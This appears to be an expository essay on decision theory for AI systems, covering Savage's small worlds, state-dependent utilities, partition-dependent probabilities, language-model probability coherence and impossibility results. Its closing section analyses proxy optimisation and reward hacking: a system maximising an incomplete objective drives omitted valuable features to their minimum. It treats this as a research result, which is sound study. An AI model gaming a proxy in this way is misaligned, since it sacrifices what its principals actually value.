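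For example, suppose the chance of Jones's holiday is 0.5. Compared with having no car, the convertible is worth 3 units if the holiday happens and 1 unit if it doesn't, for an average of 2. A ticket that awards the convertible only if the holiday happens is worth 1.5, and a ticket that awards it only if the holiday doesn't happen is worth 0.5. An observer who treats the convertible as a fixed prize will conclude that Jones thinks the holiday is three times as likely to happen as not. The formula gives the same probability, 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75. Jones's preferences are consistent, because the convertible is better than no car in both cases. With only two prizes, the fourth postulate holds automatically.

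Savage's own example has infinitely many states, because his sixth postulate requires that the world can be divided into events as improbable as one likes. The grand-world states are the points of a square with sides of length 1, and the probability of any region is its area. A small-world state specifies only a point's horizontal position, x. The prizes are zero and a few multiples of one positive function h on the square. Savage says that this small world satisfies all seven postulates. But its probability density at x is the average of h along the vertical line at x, divided by the average of h over the whole square, whereas the true density is 1 everywhere. If h is 2x, the small world gives the right half of the square a probability of 0.75 instead of the true 0.5.

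Savage called a small world that satisfies the postulates a *pseudo-microcosm*. If its probabilities and utilities also match those of the grand world, it is a *microcosm*. To his surprise, the utilities always match, because the average grand-world value of a prize is a correct utility for it in any pseudo-microcosm. The probabilities match exactly when

$$E(h-g\mid B)=E(h-g)$$

for every pair of prizes and every cell that has a positive probability. This resembles the earlier condition on a fixed objective, which required that the average value of a cell not vary with the act. Here the gap between two prizes must not vary with the state.

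Savage felt that the danger of being taken in by a pseudo-microcosm that is not a microcosm was "remote", because in some cases the condition clearly holds. For example, when numbered tickets are drawn from a drum, the value of a car to the winner does not depend on which numbers were drawn. But AI systems often have to plan around states such as the weather, the condition of the roads or a patient's health. The danger does not look remote for these systems, because such states can easily change what an outcome is worth.

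Savage was also uneasy that he could not find a practical test for the condition. Checking it directly requires valuing the prizes in grand-world detail, which the small world was supposed to avoid. He noted that if the small world satisfied the postulates, two different prizes, each with a constant value across all grand-world states, would guarantee correct probabilities. But he credited a conversation with Francesco Brambilla with making him see that the idea of such a prize already depends on the grand world.

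### One agent, two currencies

Savage assumes that the grand-world probabilities are the true ones, so any small-world probabilities that differ from them are wrong. In their 1990 paper *State-Dependent Utilities*, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane gave an example where the agent's choices cannot determine which set of probabilities is correct.

There are three states, which differ in the exchange rate between dollars and yen. The agent is indifferent among three bets, each paying $1 in a different state, and values any dollar bet in proportion to the amount at stake. If a dollar is worth the same to the agent in every state, each state must have a probability of 1/3.

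The same agent now considers bets in yen. A prize of 100 yen is worth $1 in the first state, 80 cents in the second and about 67 cents in the third, so the agent would rather bet yen on the first state. The agent is indifferent between 100 yen in the first state, 125 yen in the second and 150 yen in the third. If we assume a yen is worth the same in every state, the probabilities must be proportional to 1/100, 1/125 and 1/150.

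| State | Yen per dollar | Probability if dollars are constant | Probability if yen are constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0.3333 | 0.4054 |
| Second | 125 | 0.3333 | 0.3243 |
| Third | 150 | 0.3333 | 0.2703 |

The two models always rank acts the same way. If an act pays d₁, d₂ and d₃ dollars in the three states, its score in the dollar model is (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)/3. The yen model converts each payment to yen and multiplies it by that model's probability for the state, giving 0.4054 × 100d₁ + 0.3243 × 125d₂ + 0.2703 × 150d₃. Each term is 40.54 times the dollar payment, so the yen score is always about 121.6 times the dollar score. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of acts, so no further bet could show which model is right.

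The same trick works for any agent who maximizes expected utility. Choices reveal only the product of a state's probability and the utility of the prize in that state, and

$$p(s)\,u(x,s)=\bigl[p(s)\,k(s)\bigr]\times\left[\frac{u(x,s)}{k(s)}\right]$$

for any positive numbers k(s). After rescaling so that the new probabilities add up to 1, we have another pair of probabilities and utilities that fits the agent's choices perfectly. There are infinitely many such pairs. Savage's theorem picks out one of them by assuming that the prizes have the same utility in every state, and a different choice of prizes can pick out a different pair.

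Offering the agent both currencies would expose part of the problem. It prefers 125 yen to $1 in the first state, where the yen are worth $1.25, but prefers the dollar in the third, where they are worth 83 cents. This breaks Savage's third postulate, so dollars and yen cannot both be constant. We cannot tell from the violation which of them varies, or whether both do. If the agent is asked only about yen, no violation appears.

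### Correct inputs, wrong action

The two models agree on every choice, but combining the utilities from one with the probabilities from the other can change which choice is recommended. Suppose a system has a utility proportional to yen, which represents the agent perfectly when combined with the yen probabilities. A designer replaces those probabilities with 1/3 for each state. The system then scores 100 yen in the first state at 33.3, 125 yen in the second at 41.7 and 150 yen in the third at 50. Each prize is worth $1 in its own state, and the agent is indifferent among the three bets, but the system ranks the third strictly highest.

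The system will also give up money for this preference. It scores a bet that pays 149 yen in the first state at 49.7, so it would reject that bet for one that pays 150 yen in the third. By the agent's standards, the system has then given up a one-in-three chance of $1.49 for a one-in-three chance of $1.

The same thing can happen to a robot that delivers chocolate. Suppose 60% of days are warm. On cold days all the chocolate arrives intact, but on warm days three deliveries in five melt on the way. An intact delivery is worth 10, and a melted delivery or no delivery is worth 0, so the average delivery is worth 10 on a cold day and 4 on a warm one. Each evening, before it knows the next day's weather, the robot must choose between a battery that works only on warm days and one that works only on cold days.

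Without mentioning the weather, the designer asks customers to compare a delivery with a gamble on an intact bar. Customers who know the odds will be indifferent between a delivery and a 64% chance of an intact bar, since 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4. The designer therefore sets the value of "delivered" at 6.4, its correct average. A separate model, trained on weather records, correctly estimates the probability of a warm day at 0.6.

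| Battery | True value | Elicited utility, learned probabilities | Elicited utility, probabilities implied by choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-day | 2.4 | 3.84 | 2.4 |
| Cold-day | 4 | 2.56 | 4 |

In the third column, the robot mistakenly takes the warm-day battery, although both of its inputs are correct. The last column uses Savage's Q, the probabilities that customers' choices would imply if they treated every delivery as the same prize. Under Q, the probability of a warm day is 0.6 × 4/6.4 = 0.375, and combining Q with the utility of 6.4 gives both batteries their true values.

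0.375 is a poor forecast of warm weather, because most days are warm. A designer who checked it against the weather records would probably correct it to 0.6 without changing the utility, and the correction would make the robot choose the wrong battery. More weather data would only make the designer more confident in the change. The designer can use 0.6 safely only by setting the value of a delivery to 4 on warm days and 10 on cold days.

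A learned model can also help, because it provides information that choices alone do not. If the agent in the currency example shares the model's forecast of 1/3 for each state, the dollar is the prize with constant utility. If the shared forecast is 0.4054, 0.3243 and 0.2703, the yen is. Under some other forecast, neither would be. This works only if the agent believes the forecast, since otherwise a difference in belief will look like a difference in value.

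In *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions* (2011), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane take up the same issue in statistics. Statisticians generally treat a loss function, which measures how bad each possible error is, as a number without units. The paper examines how the currency or other unit in which a loss would actually be paid affects the ranking of decisions.

### Constant acts that nobody could perform

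One might hope to avoid the problem by deriving utilities without treating outcomes as constant. Philosophers already had another reason to want this. Gaifman and Liu (2015) point out in *Context-Dependent Utilities* that Savage tacitly assumes that for every outcome there is an act that yields it in every state. The omelette example breaks this assumption, because an act that yields a good six-egg omelette in every state would have to make one from five good eggs and a rotten one. In the picnic example, an act that always yields a refreshing swim would have to provide one to somebody who is sitting on a beach with a tennis racket.

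Gaifman and Liu's later paper, *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (2018), gives a more ordinary case, in which a traveler chooses to fly to a nearby city and finds at the airport that the airline has canceled the flight. The traveler cannot arrive by plane in that state, yet Savage's theory needs an act that produces that outcome, or an equally good one, even there. The theory also covers other strange combinations of states and outcomes. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects that an agent has to rank acts it considers impossible, such as making a nuclear attack depend on a coin flip.

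Replacing each outcome with a sum of money of equal value would make constant acts easier to imagine. Gaifman and Liu reject this replacement because it turns every decision into a choice among cash gambles, and much of the appeal of Savage's theory is that it can be used to value things other than money. Another difficulty, suggested by the currency example, is that the same sum of money may be worth more in some states than in others.

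They show instead that two constant acts are enough, provided the agent prefers one, c₁, to the other, c₀, and every act has finitely many outcomes. A bet on an event gives the agent c₁ if the event happens and c₀ if it does not. One event counts as more probable than another if the agent would rather bet on it. Together with Savage's other postulates, these comparisons determine a numerical probability for every event. For any act f that is neither better than c₁ nor worse than c₀, there is a bet exactly as good as f, and the utility of f is the probability of winning that bet. If the plane trip is as good as a bet with a 70% chance of winning, its utility is 0.7. The traveler can make this comparison without imagining arriving on a canceled flight.

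Gaifman and Liu argue that realistic decisions never need more than finitely many outcomes, so restricting the theory to them matters little. Their result makes the theory much more believable as an account of how someone could arrive at utilities. But it does not remove the mismatch, because the probabilities still come from bets on two prizes that the theory treats as constant. In the currency example, bets on "nothing" and "one dollar" would give the dollar model's probabilities, and bets on "nothing" and "100 yen" would give the yen model's.

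Still, finding two outcomes of constant value is easier than finding a whole list. For the chocolate robot, "an intact bar" and "no bar" would work, as long as customers enjoy an intact bar equally in any weather. Bets on those two outcomes would imply a probability of 0.6 for a warm day, which matches the weather records. But someone who had written only "delivered" and "not delivered" would not have thought to ask about them.

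### Whether small problems are safe ones

The economist Ken Binmore would apply Savage's theory only to small worlds, as he thinks Savage intended. On his reading, the postulates ensure that an agent's decisions are consistent with one another, but not that its beliefs are accurate. Consistency is useful because of the work needed to achieve it. A person imagines each piece of information that might arrive, considers what they would believe after getting it, and revises these snap judgments until they no longer conflict. The judgments add up to a set of probabilities only after this revision. Nobody can do this in a world whose surprises can't be listed in advance, such as scientific research or the financial system before the crisis of 2007–2008. Binmore compares using the theory there to doing flat geometry on a round earth, where the angles of a large triangle add up to more than 180 degrees.

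This is good advice about surprises, but it would not have prevented the errors above. The currency example has only three states and two kinds of money, and an agent could foresee every bet in it. The chocolate robot faces only two kinds of weather. Both errors arose because the value of a prize varied with the state, which can happen in a world of any size.

Binmore also stresses that the probabilities revealed by a person's bets need not match known frequencies. A gambler who feels lucky at roulette can satisfy all of Savage's postulates while betting as if some numbers were more likely than others. Similarly, the probability of 0.375 for a warm day and the utility of 6.4 are parts of the same summary of customers' choices, so a designer would be wrong to treat 0.375 as a weather forecast.

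Some critics take the difficulties with small worlds as a reason to give up probabilities and expected utility altogether. In a short commentary, *The small world's problem is everyone's problem* (2023), Greco thinks that theories of decision face these difficulties in general, not only probabilistic ones. The commentary responds to Conviction Narrative Theory, which explains decisions under deep uncertainty by the stories people tell themselves. Greco accuses its proponents of a double standard, because they fault probabilistic theories for failing in the grand world but praise their own theory for how it handles small ones.

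Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, illustrates the point with chess. A player can work out which positions follow from which moves without using probabilities, but neither a person nor a computer can search every possible game. Greco also uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's story about robots that reason without probabilities. The first robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, and the robot pulls the wagon out without realizing that this will bring out the bomb too. A second robot tries to deduce every consequence of pulling the wagon, and is still working through trivial ones when the bomb goes off. A third is told to ignore irrelevant consequences, and the bomb goes off while it is listing them.

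Greco concludes that any decision has two stages. The agent first settles on a manageable simplification of the problem, by a process nobody understands well, and then analyzes it. If every theory of choice needs the first stage, the difficulty of that stage is no reason to avoid using expected utility in the second.

That is a persuasive case for simplifying, but the mismatch between utilities and probabilities arises only when a method obtains the two separately and then multiplies them. A system that learned directly from experience which battery led to better results would not make this mistake, though it might make others. Expected utility calculations can also avoid it by using Joyce's partition-invariant rule, which assigns a utility to each outcome together with the state in which it occurs.

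Adding a state for "anything else" is a common way to guard against what a small world leaves out, but Greco argues that it cannot cover everything. A poker player might list the opponent's possible hands, plus a catch-all for hands nobody has thought of. The player's table would still list winning the money as the certain outcome of calling a bet with the better hand, even though the opponent might be angry enough at losing to shoot the winner. A world detailed enough to rule out every such possibility would be too large to analyze. Greco instead proposes that agents be ready to replace their small world when they learn something it has no room for. For instance, when customers complain about melted chocolate, the robot cannot record the complaints as evidence about anything on its list, which has no entry for melting, so somebody has to give it a new list.

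## How the list of states changes the probabilities

If an agent bases a probability partly on how many states are on its list, adding states can change its probabilities even when the added states carry no new information. The agent can then choose the wrong action even though its utility is correct for every state on the list.

### Equal probabilities over listed states

A robot must decide whether to set out with a battery that nobody has tested. It gains 10 if the battery works, loses 8 if the battery fails, and gets 0 if it stays put. With no evidence about the battery, the robot gives every state on its list the same probability. If the states are "works" and "fails", setting out is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = +1, so the robot sets out. Then an engineer replaces "fails" with "cable fault" and "cell fault". Each of the three states now has a probability of 1/3, so setting out is worth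 (10 − 8 − 8)/3 = −2, and the robot stays put.

The battery and the utilities are the same in both cases. Each fault has a utility of −8, so −8 was the correct utility for "fails". Jeffrey's rule gives the same value on both lists only if "fails" is as probable as the two faults together. But the robot assigns "fails" a probability of 1/2 on the short list and the two faults a combined 2/3 on the long one.

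If the list has m ways of working and n ways of failing, the score for setting out is (10m − 8n)/(m + n), which is positive whenever m is more than 0.8n. Splitting "works" into "works on the first try" and "works on the second try" would bring the score back to +1, so whoever writes the list can make the score positive or negative by choosing which states to split.

Philosophers call the robot's method the *principle of indifference*. *Framing Contingencies* (Ahn and Ergin, 2007) describes a mistake the mathematician Jean d'Alembert made with it. D'Alembert put the probability of at least one head in two coin tosses at 2/3, because he treated three possibilities as equally likely: a head on the first toss, a head only on the second, and no head. But the first possibility covers two of the four equally likely sequences, so the correct answer is 3/4.

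Evidence weakens the influence of the list. A common method adds one imaginary observation of each listed state to the real counts. The robot should set out if the probability of "works" is above 4/9. Suppose batteries of this type work in two of four trials. The probability of "works" is then 3/6 with the short list and 3/7 with the long list, so the robot should still set out only with the short list. After four successes in eight trials, the probabilities are 5/10 and 5/11, and the robot should set out with either list.

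### Ahn and Ergin's model

People usually know something about the states, so the list only partly determines their probabilities. Ahn and Ergin model this and give an example from health insurance. One policy lists a $500 deductible for "surgery". Another lists $500 for "laminotomy", an operation on the spine, and $500 for "other surgeries". The coverage is the same, but a buyer might pay more for the second policy because it mentions an operation the buyer had not considered. Standard decision theory treats the two policies as one act, so it cannot describe this preference.

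Ahn and Ergin instead give the agent a separate ranking of acts for each partition. Every event E has a weight ν(E), and when the agent reads a list of events E₁ to Eₙ, it divides each weight by the total:

$$P(E_i)=\frac{\nu(E_i)}{\nu(E_1)+\dots+\nu(E_n)}$$

It then calculates expected utility from these probabilities in the usual way, with the same utility function for every list. Giving every event a weight of 1 produces the principle of indifference.

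Ahn and Ergin also consider a compromise, ν(E) = αμ(E) + (1 − α), where μ is an ordinary probability and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot's evidence supports a probability of 0.6 for "works" and 0.2 for each fault, which makes setting out worth 2.8. With α = 0.5, the short list has weights of 0.8 and 0.7, and setting out scores +1.6. The long list has weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, so the probability of "works" falls to 0.4, setting out scores −0.8, and the robot wrongly stays. The robot makes the right choice on both lists only if α is above about 0.68.

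Ahn and Ergin prove which preferences fit the model. On any single list, the agent must satisfy the ordinary axioms of expected utility:

- It can compare any two acts, and its comparisons are transitive.
- Mixing two acts with the same third act, in the same proportions, does not change their order.
- No act is so good or so bad that a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.
- The agent is not indifferent among all acts.
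- Its ranking of prizes does not depend on the state or on the list.

An observer who saw the agent's choices on only one list would therefore find nothing wrong with them.

A further axiom, the *Sure-Thing Principle*, links the probabilities from different lists. If two acts differ only inside some event, the agent's preference between them must not depend on what they both yield outside it. In this model, the preference therefore also cannot depend on how finely the list divides the states outside the event. For example, splitting "works" into several states would change the probability of each fault, but not how likely a cable fault is relative to a cell fault.

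These axioms are enough if each new list refines the one before, as when nobody can forget a possibility once somebody has mentioned it. If the agent can face any list in any order, it must also satisfy *Binary Bet Acyclicity*. This axiom applies to a series of bets, each on an event that cannot occur together with the next one. If the agent strictly prefers each bet to the next, it must not strictly prefer the last bet to the first. Without this axiom, the agent might judge two events equally likely when it compares them through intermediate events, but judge one twice as likely as the other when it compares them directly, and no single set of weights would fit both judgments.

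The list does not affect the probabilities when the weights are *additive*, meaning an event's weight equals the sum of the weights of its parts. The weight of "fails" is then the weight of "cable fault" plus the weight of "cell fault", and "works" has the same probability on both lists. Given the ordinary axioms, the agent has additive weights exactly when its preference between two acts is the same on every list that can describe both.

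Ahn and Ergin also show that, if the agent can face every possible list, any dependence on the list produces a cycle somewhere in its preferences. The battery robot with equal probabilities has such a cycle. It prefers setting out to staying, because the short list is enough to describe both. Describing a free voucher worth 0.1 if a cell fails requires the long list, on which setting out with the voucher scores about −1.97, so the robot prefers staying to setting out with the voucher. It also prefers setting out with the voucher to setting out without it, which completes the cycle.

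### Experiments on human judgment

Psychologists have studied this effect since 1978, when Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked car mechanics to judge the probability that a particular part was the reason a car wouldn't start. The mechanics' answers depended on whether the list of causes spelled out that part's components. As Ahn and Ergin point out, the mechanics had surely heard of these faults before, so they had probably overlooked some of them until they saw them listed.

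In a later experiment, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked people how likely Sunday was to be the hottest day of the coming week. Some wordings encouraged people to think of the other six days as a single alternative, and others to think of each day separately. Assigning equal probabilities to the alternatives would give Sunday 1/2 in the first case and 1/7 in the second. People's answers differed between the two wordings and were partly biased toward those values. Forgetting cannot explain this difference, because people already know the days of the week.

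The effect is weaker when people know the subject. Fox and Robert Clemen asked business students at Duke University to judge the probabilities of salary ranges for graduates of their own program and of Harvard Law School. How the researchers divided the ranges had a large effect on the estimates for Harvard and a much smaller one on those for Duke.

People show a similar pattern when they divide things other than probability. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) report six studies in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*. In four of them, the grouping of the options affected how people divided money among beneficiaries, spread experiences over time or chose from a menu. In the other two, the effect was weaker among people with more relevant experience and among people with stronger preferences.

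Ahn and Ergin's formula extends *support theory*, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994. In support theory, the judged probability of A rather than B is the support for A divided by the total support for both. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to rate the strength of basketball teams from 1 to 100 and, separately, to judge the home team's chance of winning particular games. The ratings closely predicted the judged probabilities (R² = 0.97). The theory also predicts that separate judgments of three or more exclusive possibilities add up to more than 1, and that listing an event's parts makes it seem more likely.

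*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) gives more recent figures, based on the answers of 553 Americans. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, they judged the chances that Joe Biden and Donald Trump would win particular states. The probabilities for the two candidates in one state should add up to 1, but people missed this total by 0.248 on average. The probabilities for the four possible results in a pair of states should also add up to 1, but people missed that total by 1.250 on average. A total cannot fall short of 1 by more than 1, so much of this error must come from people whose four probabilities added up to far more than 1.

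### Language models

Imannezhad and colleagues also gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the same questions, and it missed the correct totals by only 0.00004 and 0.001. However, the model had access to its seven most recent answers. The questions about single states came first, so when it estimated Trump's chance in Ohio, it often had its recent answer about Biden's chance there. GPT-5 was less consistent when estimating the probability of two events happening together. In 18.8% of those judgments, it gave the pair a higher probability than one of the events alone, compared with 58.5% for people.

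Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, reported that earlier models often broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled human errors. Newer tests show that models differ greatly, and that some make the opposite errors.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) reports the most direct test of splitting an event. Li and colleagues took 160 short texts, each of which fit exactly one of three labels, and asked about each label in a separate question, so the three probabilities should add up to 1. For Jev, a commercial model built to answer with probabilities, they added up to 1.14 on average, which is too high, as support theory predicts for people. For the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, the total was only 0.71 when Li and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the model's first output token. Support theory also predicts that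 a model will give a higher probability when the question spells out "either X or Y" instead of "not Z", but this wording lowered the probability by 0.050 for Jev and 0.063 for Qwen.

Some of Jev's answers look like a pull toward equal probabilities. A yes-or-no question has two possible answers, so such a pull would move each probability toward 1/2. Exactly one of the three labels applies, so the average probability should be 1/3 for a single label and 2/3 for "either X or Y". Jev's averages were 0.380 and 0.624, both closer to 1/2. The compromise weights described above, with α at about 0.84, would produce almost exactly these figures. But they would also produce 0.62 for "not Z", where Jev averaged 0.674, so a pull toward equal probabilities is at best a partial explanation. It does not fit Qwen, which gave too low a probability to all three kinds of statement.

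Errors of this size can affect a decision. Jev's probability for "either X or Y" was 0.137 lower, on average, than the sum of its probabilities for X and Y. Suppose a model made the same error about the battery, and the robot added the model's separate probabilities for the two faults instead of asking for the probability of either one. With a loss of 8 for a failure, the score for setting out would fall by about 1.1, from +1 to about −0.1, and the robot would stay.

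In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) divided the next day's possible stock returns into four ranges and asked 15 models separately for the probability of each range and each combination of ranges. They then calculated the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against those probabilities, which is zero if the probabilities are consistent. In one example, a model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to one or the other. A gambler who buys the two separate bets and sells the combined one, staking a third of a unit on each, makes about 0.011 whatever happens.

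Average profits ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. For GPT-OSS-120B, adding the past frequency of each range to the prompt reduced the profit, and adding a news headline about the company increased it. Irrelevant details could raise the profit tenfold.

Splitting a question into cases also has mixed effects on accuracy. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven models for the probability of an event and then, separately, for the probability of each possible hidden cause and of the event given each cause. Combining the later answers should reproduce the first one. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came within 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger gaps, equivalent to roughly 7 to 9 points for probabilities near one half, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Where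 Gemini's two answers differed most, the combined answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answer was more accurate on average, so a designer cannot assume that using a finer list will improve a model's estimate.

### Choosing without probabilities

The problem comes from assigning probabilities without evidence. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) proves that no rule that avoids using probabilities can satisfy all five of the following conditions.

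| Condition | What it requires | Rules that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion Consistency | Adding an option does not change the ranking of the others | Minimax regret |
| Pairwise State Symmetry | If two options differ only by swapping their outcomes between two states, neither more probable than the other, they are equally good | None of the rules listed here |
| State-Individuation Invariance | Splitting a state into two duplicates does not change the ranking | Equal probabilities, leximin |
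| Strong Statewise Dominance | An option that is never worse and sometimes better is preferred | Maximin, Hurwicz, minimax regret |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Protective criterion |

A delivery example illustrates the proof. A robot can take a parcel to the customer's front door, which is worth 2 if the customer is at home and 1 if the customer is out. Leaving it with a neighbor is worth 1 if the customer is at home and 2 if the customer is out. The robot has no information about which state is more likely. Pairwise State Symmetry implies that the two plans are equally good.

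Now split "out" into "at work" and "at the shops", and add a third plan, which is to phone first.

| Plan | At home | At work | At the shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front door | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbor | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Phone first | 2 | 2 | 1 |

State-Individuation Invariance and Expansion Consistency together require that the front door and the neighbor remain equally good. The neighbor and phoning first differ only by swapping the outcomes for "at home" and "at the shops". Symmetry makes them equally good when they are the only two options, and Expansion Consistency keeps them equally good when the front door is also available. By transitivity, phoning first and the front door are then equally good. But phoning first is never worse than the front door and is better if the customer is at work, so Strong Statewise Dominance requires the robot to prefer phoning first.

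At least one of the conditions must be dropped, and dropping any of them has a drawback. Without Expansion Consistency, adding an option that the robot does not choose can change which of the others it chooses. For example, *minimax regret* ranks each plan by the most it could fall short of the best available plan. Suppose one plan scores 3 in the first of two states and 0 in the second, while another scores 0 and 2. Their greatest shortfalls are 2 and 3, so the first plan ranks higher. If a third plan that scores 0 and 5 is added, the first two plans' greatest shortfalls become 5 and 3, and the second plan now ranks above the first.

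Giving up Pairwise State Symmetry means caring more about a payoff in one state than in another without thinking that state more likely. A robot with evidence about how likely the states are can keep the condition. If its records support probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 for the three states, "at home" is more probable than "at the shops", so the condition no longer applies to that pair. The three plans are then worth 1.5, 1.5 and 1.75, and the contradiction disappears.

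Without Strong Statewise Dominance, the robot may fail to prefer a plan that is better in some states and worse in none. Maximin gives all three plans a value of 1, their worst outcome, so it cannot recommend phoning first over the front door. The *Hurwicz rule*, which averages an option's best and worst outcomes with fixed weights, produces the same tie.

Without Transitivity, the robot can rank the front door and the neighbor as equally good, and the neighbor and phoning first as equally good, yet prefer phoning first to the front door. No numerical objective can represent this, because the two ties would give all three plans the same score. Scoring plans therefore guarantees Transitivity, and it also guarantees Expansion Consistency if each plan's score does not depend on the other plans. A designer who uses such scores must give up one of the other three conditions.

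Dropping State-Individuation Invariance brings back the battery problem, even for some rules that do not use probabilities. *Leximin* compares the worst outcomes of two plans and, if they tie, compares the next worst. It ranks the front door and the neighbor equally when the list has two states. After the split, their outcomes from worst to best are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 2, so leximin ranks the neighbor higher.

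Binmore regards State-Individuation Invariance as indispensable and rejects equal probabilities because they violate it. Gustafsson replies that this objection would also rule out every plausible alternative. That reply depends on the strong version of dominance, but Binmore's list of indispensable conditions includes only a weaker version, which applies when one option is better in *every* state. Maximin satisfies the weaker version and the other four conditions, so Binmore's list is consistent. However, a designer who relies on this defense has to accept a rule under which phoning first has no advantage.

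The battery robot's two lists would agree if equal probabilities were given to each option's possible *outcomes* instead of to the states. Setting out can lead only to 10 or −8, so it would score +1 on both lists. However, the front door and phoning first can each lead only to 1 or 2, so they would tie, and the robot would again ignore the free improvement.

A principled rule for listing states would also solve the problem. Gustafsson considers treating two states as distinct only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. The rule has to cover all possible options, not just the available ones, because otherwise adding an option could change the list and therefore the ranking of the other options. Gustafsson expects this to produce an enormous number of states. The battery robot would have to list cable faults separately even if it had no spare cable, as well as every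 other fault that some conceivable tool could fix.

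## Optimising a utility that leaves features out

The battery robot went wrong because of its probabilities. An objective can also produce a bad result when nothing is uncertain, if it leaves out something valuable that a system can give up for a higher score. Neth gives the example of a university department that measures its research by the number of papers it publishes. Aiming for more papers improves the research at first. But time is limited and the count leaves out the papers' significance and originality, so the department ends up publishing many variations on a single paper.

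In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled what happens when an AI optimises a utility that leaves features out, and looked for the conditions under which the outcome must be bad. Neth uses the same model but argues for different conditions.

### States as lists of features

In the model, a state is a list of numbers, one for each *feature* that matters. True utility rises whenever any feature rises. The proxy depends on only some of the features and rises whenever any of those rises. Each feature has a lower bound. Raising any feature uses resources, and a state is feasible only if the total it uses is within a fixed limit. The system moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible. Unlike Savage's states, these states result from what the system does.

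Ignoring a feature merges all the states that differ only in that feature. If a state is a pair (x, y) and the proxy depends only on x, every state with x = 3 falls into one cell, whatever its value of y. The delivery robot's objective merged broken and intact parcels in the same way. Within a cell, states with less y use less of the budget, which leaves more for x. Maximising x therefore favours the worst states in the cell.

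In Neth's example, x is happiness, y is beauty, and true utility is x + y. Neither feature can fall below 0, and the budget requires

$$2^x+2^y\le 20$$

The proxy is x alone, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure. The table lists the maximum happiness the budget allows at several levels of beauty.

| Beauty (y) | Most happiness possible (x) | True utility (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
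| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The first row is the best feasible state. The last row has the highest proxy score, so the system ends up there. Giving up the last unit of beauty gains only 0.08 of happiness, but it still raises the proxy score.

### Why unmentioned features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the system settles on a state that maximizes the proxy, every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound in that state. To prove this, suppose a state maximizes the proxy while some unmentioned feature k is above its lower bound.

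1. Lower k by a small amount, keeping it above its bound. The proxy score stays the same, because the proxy does not depend on k.
2. Cost rises with every feature, so lowering k frees part of the budget.
3. Cost changes continuously, so the freed budget pays for a small increase in some mentioned feature j.
4. The proxy rises with j, so the new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score. The original state therefore did not maximize the proxy, which contradicts the assumption.

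The proof does not use the true utility. If true utility were x and the proxy were y, the system would drive x, the only thing of value, to its minimum. The proof does assume that every unmentioned feature competes with the mentioned ones for the budget. If careful packing both protected parcels and made them quicker to load, a robot with an objective based on speed would pack carefully anyway. The theorem also concerns only the final state, so it does not show how quickly the features fall.

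A system that gives some weight to the true goal may leave the omitted features well above their minimum. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) prove that an agent maximizing a weighted mixture of its evaluation and the true objective puts too little effort into what the evaluation omits, though not necessarily none. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had shown in 1991 that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure.

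Neth's example fits Wang and Huang's model. An agent that gives equal weight to the proxy, x, and the true utility, x + y, settles at about (3.74, 2.74), with a true utility of 6.47, close to the best possible. With 90% of the weight on the proxy, its true utility is about 5.05. It gives up beauty entirely only when the proxy's share exceeds about 95%. So even a little weight on the true utility can prevent much of the damage, but someone still has to build that weight into the system.

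### Whether maximizing the proxy must do harm

Driving a feature to its minimum is not always harmful. It lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25 if Neth's system starts at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the system starts at (2, 2). In another of Neth's examples, true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and the budget is x + y ≤ 5. With lower bounds of 0, the state (0, 5) maximizes both the proxy and true utility, so ignoring x does no harm.

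Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for harm is *compactness*. A set of states is compact if it includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. The condition ignores the lower bounds and requires that, for every level of utility, the states within budget that have at least that much utility form a compact set. A system that keeps moving in any one direction must therefore eventually exceed the budget or fall below the chosen level of utility.

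Their second theorem shows that this condition holds exactly when unlimited harm is guaranteed. The guarantee means that for any level of utility, any proxy that omits a feature, and any feature it omits, maximizing the proxy takes true utility below that level if the omitted feature's lower bound is low enough.

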